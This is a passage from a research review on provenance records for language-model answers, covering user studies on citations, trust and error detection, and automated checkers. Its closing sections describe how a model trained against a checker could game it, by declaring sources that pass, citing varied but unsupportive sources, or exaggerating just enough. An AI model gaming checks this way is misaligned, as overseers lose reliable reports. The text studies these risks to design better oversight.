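Another method is to destroy the key that decrypts the content. In the Agent Flight Recorder, destroying the key for a single event is not enough, because anyone with the key for its batch can recalculate it. The batch key is itself derived from a master secret, so the operator also has to prevent that secret from being used to recreate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this method satisfies the GDPR, since the remaining data might still identify someone. For example, if the erased text was short, someone could guess it and check the guess against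 the remaining hash, unless the system had added a random value before hashing.

Erasure also limits what an auditor can check, a conflict that Wang and colleagues list as an open problem. Storing personal details separately from public sources reduces this loss. If the hospital deletes the patient's details from the doctor's question but keeps the article and the answer, an auditor can still test whether the article supports the 30 percent figure. But the auditor can no longer repeat the influence test faithfully, because it needs the whole prompt.

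## Whether provenance helps people and automated checkers find errors

Reviewing a full provenance record takes so much time that the record is worth keeping only if it helps people catch mistakes. For example, a model might tell a doctor that relapses fell by 30 percent when the source article gives that figure for hospital admissions. Studies of whether these records help people catch mistakes measure several different outcomes.

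| Outcome | In the doctor's case | When a change means better oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The doctor finds the answer believable | Only if trust follows accuracy |
| Reliance | The doctor acts on the answer | Only if reliance falls for wrong answers more than for right ones |
| Checking | The doctor opens the article | Only if opening it exposes mistakes |
| Errors found | The doctor notices that the figure describes admissions | Always, unless the doctor also rejects more correct claims |
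| Time | The minutes the doctor spends | Never by itself, since time is the cost of the other gains |

### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. The software found the citations by searching Google after the chatbot had answered, so the chatbot did not use them to write its answers. For some participants, the software replaced these citations with random links from other people's questions.

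Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence is weak. In their regression, citations add 0.39 points and randomness subtracts 0.27, so random citations raise trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations. The regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

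Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number to see the web address. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, and those who checked more tended to report less trust. Sceptical people may check more often, or an odd address may make people sceptical, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations because participants chose when to check. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations. But participants who had checked a citation did not rate the chatbot's later answers significantly lower, even when the links were random.

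The experiment did not measure the answers' accuracy, so it shows that citations can make an answer more believable, but not whether they help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

### PaperTrail: less trust, similar editing

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested claim-level provenance with working researchers. Their system answers questions about scientific papers. A model splits the papers into claims beforehand and each answer into claims when it arrives, and the system matches the two sets. Teal cards show the papers' claims that the answer includes, and red cards show relevant claims it omits. In the comparison interface, which resembles ordinary citations, clicking a highlighted sentence shows the source text.

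Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used both interfaces. They edited a model's summary of four papers about Mars missions in one task, and its defence of one of those papers against possible criticism in the other. Each draft had about 300 words, and the instructions suggested 20 minutes per task.

| Average | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
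| Trust in the model, 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text, 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |
| Clicks on provenance features | 8.26 | 12.47 | No |

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail but edited its drafts about as much. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour, which they attribute partly to time pressure and a cluttered interface. But their measure of reliance makes it difficult to say whether oversight improved:

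reliance = 1 − LD(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

Here x is the draft and y is the edited text, both without common words such as "the". LD is the number of edits between them, as in the formula for RARR's revisions, but in words instead of characters. Suppose a draft has 180 words after the common ones are removed, including one wrong figure. A participant who corrects only the figure scores 1 − 1/180, or 0.994, which counts as almost complete reliance. Another who changes 45 other words but not the figure scores 0.75. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not count the errors in the drafts before or after editing, so either interface could have helped people correct more errors.

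The cards also described the chatbot's answers rather than the drafts. To check a sentence in a draft, a participant had to ask the chatbot about it, read the cards and then make any correction. New questions took about 90 seconds to process, but prepared questions had instant answers. More than half the participants mentioned time constraints, and one spent the session checking the chatbot's responses and "didn't make any edits to the text".

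The drop in trust isn't clearly an improvement either. A short answer about four long papers has to leave something out, so red cards could make people distrust a good answer. The matching was also imperfect. The extraction step found 62 percent of the reference claims in one test and 88 percent in another.

The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study. Some had finished quickly without using the interface, some had entered gibberish, and others reported that delays had kept them from engaging with the information. The researchers made these decisions without looking at the main outcomes, but the remaining 26 people were probably more engaged than the full group. A sample of 26 is also too small to rule out a moderate effect on editing.

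### Sources that expose a wrong answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured reliance separately for right and wrong answers. In their experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, three links, or both.

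Without an explanation, links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers fell from 78.2 to 68.2 percent, and agreement with right answers rose from 67.2 to 73.4 percent. People also spent longer on wrong answers, 1.39 minutes on average instead of 0.89.

The next table shows how often participants answered correctly. The last column is a projection for a model that is right 90 percent of the time, assuming people would treat its answers the same way.

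| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average in the experiment | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

An explanation made people more likely to accept any answer, which hurts when the model is often wrong and helps when it is usually right. For responses with links, an explanation begins to help when the model is right about 57 percent of the time. Someone who accepted every answer from the model that is right 90 percent of the time would score 90 percent, well above all four projections. Participants rejected many right answers because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

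The links helped less than they could have. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer only 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who saw links but did not click, and those who clicked may also have been more careful in other ways. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links also raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

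Kim and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, to justify each wrong answer. The links it gave led to real pages with mostly accurate information, and a careful reader could often use them to find the mistake. A source that repeated the mistake would not help the reader find it, and might make the answer more convincing.

Contradictions within an answer also helped people notice that it was wrong. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3 percent when it did not. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

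### Showing what contradicts a sentence

*ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find more problems when an interface shows contradicting evidence as well as support. Its links connect whole sentences rather than single claims. Thirty people read 15 answers with their sources and decided whether to cite each of 35 sentences unchanged. For 20 of the sentences, the sources contained both supporting and contradicting evidence, so the correct decision was not to cite them unchanged.

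| What participants saw | Contradicted sentences they correctly rejected |
|---|---|
| Full sources without highlights | 27.9% |
| Supporting sentences in green | 23.4% |
| Supporting sentences in green and contradicting ones in red | 51.9% |

Chu and colleagues registered the comparison between the two highlighted versions in advance. With red highlights, people still made the right decision on 85.8 percent of the sentences that had only supporting evidence, so they were not just rejecting everything. People scored slightly lower with green highlights alone than with plain sources, though the difference could be due to chance. Chu and colleagues suggest that people took the green highlights as a sign that the evidence was complete.

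This is better evidence than a change in trust because it measures correct decisions. Participants still accepted almost half of the contradicted sentences when the contradiction was shown in red. This may be partly because they had only two options and could not choose to cite a sentence with a caveat.

Human annotators made the highlights, so the experiment shows the benefit of accurate links rather than program-generated ones. The task also tested whether people noticed conflicts between sources, not whether they would notice that a model had attached a real number to the wrong outcome, as in the doctor's case.

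### How often people open sources

Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked a link in about 26 percent of the cases where links were available. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and the rate was 63.8 percent, so the setting evidently makes a large difference.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Students hovered over about 22 percent of ChatGPT's references and clicked about 12 percent, the highest rates for any of the chatbots. Satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is small, and mouse logs miss references that students read without hovering or clicking.

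People may not accurately report how much they check. Rao and colleagues describe a survey from the GhostCite project in which 87 percent of researchers said they always verify citations from AI, yet 42 percent copied reference entries without checking them.

In ordinary conversations, users may have no source to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The chatbot referred to research, experts or another authority in 31.9 percent of them but wrote out a web address in only 1.33 percent, though the saved conversations may lack some links that users saw on screen.

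Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of these exchanges. This rate doesn't show how often they found an error, because a language model classified the replies without assessing whether the answers were correct. It also excludes checks that users didn't mention, such as opening a source and finding that it supports the claim.

### Whether people prefer heavily cited answers

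If people judge an answer by its number of citations, a developer can please them without making the answer easier to verify. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous AI search answers to their own questions. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how a difference between two answers changes the odds that a user prefers one:

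log(odds that A wins) = strength of A − strength of B + β · (difference in a feature)

Users tended to prefer answers with more citations (β = 0.209). In about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to check whether cited pages supported the claims. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so a one-unit increase on the study's normalised scale was associated with about 33 percent and 31 percent higher odds of winning, respectively. These results are correlations, and answers with many citations may have had other qualities that users liked.

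The preference for answers with more citations does not hold everywhere. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) looked only at comparisons in which both answers cited news, and the number of citations no longer had a significant effect on users' preferences. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, users preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed.

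Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, adjusting for differences in length and content. They measured the variety of an answer's sources by entropy, −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of citations that go to source i. Four citations score 2 if each goes to a different source and 0 if all go to the same one. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

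Researchers comparing answers in a scientific field may be better than visitors to a public website at recognising a useless citation, and they could also consult the cited sources. But their votes don't show that they found more errors, because a preferred answer can still contain a false claim.

### Why the studies disagree

The task probably explains much of the difference. Kim and colleagues asked questions with a definite answer that a linked page might contain. Chu and colleagues made participants look at the evidence for every sentence and give a verdict. In the PaperTrail study, participants had to decide what to check, find the problem, and write a correction, and they could submit a readable draft without doing any of this.

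Time pressure made the last task harder. A reviewer with 20 minutes for two pages of unfamiliar science can check only a few claims, and PaperTrail's delays used up some of that time. One participant said the deadline made them rely more on the AI and revise less. Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, spent only about half a minute longer on a wrong answer when it had links. A doctor between appointments may be closer to the situation of PaperTrail's participants, though the doctor's question is shorter.

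The interface also affects which errors a person tends to notice. Green highlights direct attention to agreement, and Chu and colleagues' participants often missed disagreement elsewhere. Red highlights showed them the conflict as they made their decision. InkSync's warnings similarly drew attention to new information, and its users caught more planted errors with them. With a list of links, the reader must choose a page and find the relevant sentence.

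The positive results also relied on unusually good provenance. Kim and colleagues used real, mostly accurate pages, and Chu and colleagues used human annotations. Public systems often cite pages that don't support their claims. Weak citations like these might help a careful reader detect a bad answer, but they might also reassure the many people who don't open the links.

These explanations are plausible but largely untested, because the studies differ in several ways at once. The clearest comparisons come from within single experiments, and they show that adding contradicting evidence improves decisions and that adding an explanation can weaken the benefit of links.

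### Giving an automated checker something to look up

Researchers gave checkers supporting quotes before they proposed full provenance records. GopherCite, a DeepMind system from 2022, backed its answers with quotes copied word for word from web pages, and people rated whether the quotes supported the answers. In some experiments on debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who has not read the source text. The models can quote the text, and software marks the quotes that match it exactly. The judge can then spot invented quotes, but a debater can still mislead by choosing an unrepresentative excerpt.

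*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* makes a more general argument for giving a checker information beyond the answer's wording. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it does not. A supervisor rewards the model's answers during training, but investigates a claim only if this costs no more than a budget B. The argument then runs as follows:

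1. The model writes the same plausible answer in both cases.
2. Investigating it would cost more than B, so the supervisor sees only the text.
3. The text is identical in both cases, so the reward is too.
4. Training therefore changes the model in the same way in both cases, and the reward cannot teach it to answer in one and decline in the other.

Adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on. Provenance can help by making claims easier to investigate. If the answer includes an identifier for the study, a program can look up the study, and the check may then be feasible with the resources available.

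The proof applies only if the supervisor never investigates the cases that take a lot of effort to check. Occasional spot checks of those cases would produce different rewards for a real study and an invented one. Learning from these checks could be slow, but the proof would no longer rule it out.

The paper's main experiment compares ways to allocate a limited number of checks. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered 200 questions. Half had a known answer, and the rest were about subjects such as invented people, fictional diseases and future events. A judge selected 10, 20 or 30 percent of the answers for verification, and the system replaced the fabrications it found with a refusal. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

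| How the judge selected answers | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Length of the answer | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Entropy and citation lookup | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It can help a judge decide which answers to check, but it contains no information about sources. Selecting answers at random would give an expected accuracy of at most about 78, 81 and 83 percent, so length and entropy were both useful for selecting answers.

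Only the last row tests provenance. For questions about citations, the judge used a program that checked whether the cited source existed. This changed accuracy by −0.6, +1.0 and +1.6 percentage points compared with entropy alone. Citation questions were a minority of the test, which limited the possible gain.

The lookup was useful for those questions because entropy was misleading. The models had little uncertainty when they invented plausible citations and more when they gave the details of real ones. But the lookup did not test whether a source supported a claim, so a real article on the wrong drug would have passed. The experiment is therefore evidence for looking up references, but it does not show whether a complete claim-level record is useful.

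### Showing the checker more of the source

Chu and colleagues tested more directly what a checker needs to see. They trained two versions of a 395-million-parameter model on the same human labels. One version read a single answer sentence with a single source sentence, while the other read the whole answer and all the sources together.

| | Isolated pairs | Full answer and sources |
|---|---|---|
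| F1 for supporting sentences | 72.3 | 75.6 |
| F1 for contradicting sentences | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Natural contradictions found | 1 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

The wider view helped mainly with contradictions. Half of the natural contradictions required information from more than one sentence, and the version limited to isolated pairs found none of these. A provenance record should therefore store the passage around the cited sentence and any conflicting sources.

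The size of the improvement is less certain. Annotators wrote most of the test's contradictions and put them in separate documents, so the second version may have learned partly to recognise such documents. When the researchers shuffled the source sentences, its F1 for contradictions fell to 70.4. They interpret this as evidence that the program uses the structure of the text, but it could use that structure either to find contradictions or to recognise those documents. The result for natural contradictions is reassuring, but it is based on only 24 cases.

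### Training a model against its checker

A checker's mistakes matter more once a developer uses its verdicts as a reward, because training makes a model better at producing whatever the checker accepts. If votes like those in Search Arena were the reward, an irrelevant citation would raise it almost as much as a supporting one. Even a reward based on ablation can have side effects. SelfCite's model, for example, learned to cite more text until its developers corrected for length.

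Hou and colleagues show how a judge without access to sources might distort training. They gave four open models the same pairs of answers that researchers had compared and asked them to consider the "appropriate use of citations", without supplying the cited papers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points when people judged. The effect of the number of citations varied between models. For Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a reward model, a one-standard-deviation increase in that number lowered an answer's chance by 12.8 points.

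A model trained to score well with Skywork would probably learn to cite fewer and more varied sources, whether or not they support the claims. This resembles the situation in the proof, because the judge cannot reward a true citation more than an equally plausible false one.

Giving the judge the sources would remove that weakness but leave others. In the ForceBench test, judges given the right passage often failed to penalise a slightly exaggerated claim. If users also prefer confident answers, a model could learn to exaggerate just enough to please them and still pass the support test.

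Training can also make the signals a checker uses less reliable. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* argues that ordinary training does not let a model change its entropy independently of its accuracy, but leaves open whether training aimed directly at entropy could break that connection. Honest refusals cause a related problem, because a well-trained model can decline to answer with the same low entropy it has when stating a fact.

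How a model could game a provenance check depends on whether it controls the record. If a model declares its own sources, training can teach it to declare whatever passes the check. It cannot rewrite a retrieval log kept by separate software, but it could learn to search only for pages that support its planned answer. A developer could guard against both by keeping some tests out of training, such as changing a fact in the source to see whether the answer changes too. If the model's scores rose only on the tests used as rewards, it would probably have learned to exploit them.

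### The trials these studies leave undone

None of these experiments measured how many errors reviewers find when given a complete claim-level record. PaperTrail's design comes closest, but its main behavioural measure is the amount of editing. Kim et al. and Chu et al. count correct decisions, but they test only links and highlighted sentences. No participant in the three studies saw influence-test results, a revision history or a dependency map, so the studies cannot show whether those parts of the record are worth a reviewer's time.

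Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in realistic answers, such as a number for the wrong outcome, an exaggerated claim, and advice based on a retracted article. They would randomly assign reviewers to receive the answer alone, the answer with ordinary citations, or the answer with its full provenance record. Reviewers would work to a deadline typical of their jobs, and the researchers would count the errors they found, the correct claims they wrongly rejected, and the minutes they spent. A program should create the records, and its mistakes should be left in, because hand-corrected records would show only what provenance could achieve at its best.

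The same answers could test automated checkers. One checker would judge every claim three times, first from the text alone, then with the cited passages, and then with the full record. The citation lookup in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* and the two versions of Chu and colleagues' program each cover only a small part of this comparison. A further experiment would train one model against the checker with citations and another against the checker with full records. People not involved in the training would then look for errors in both models' new answers.
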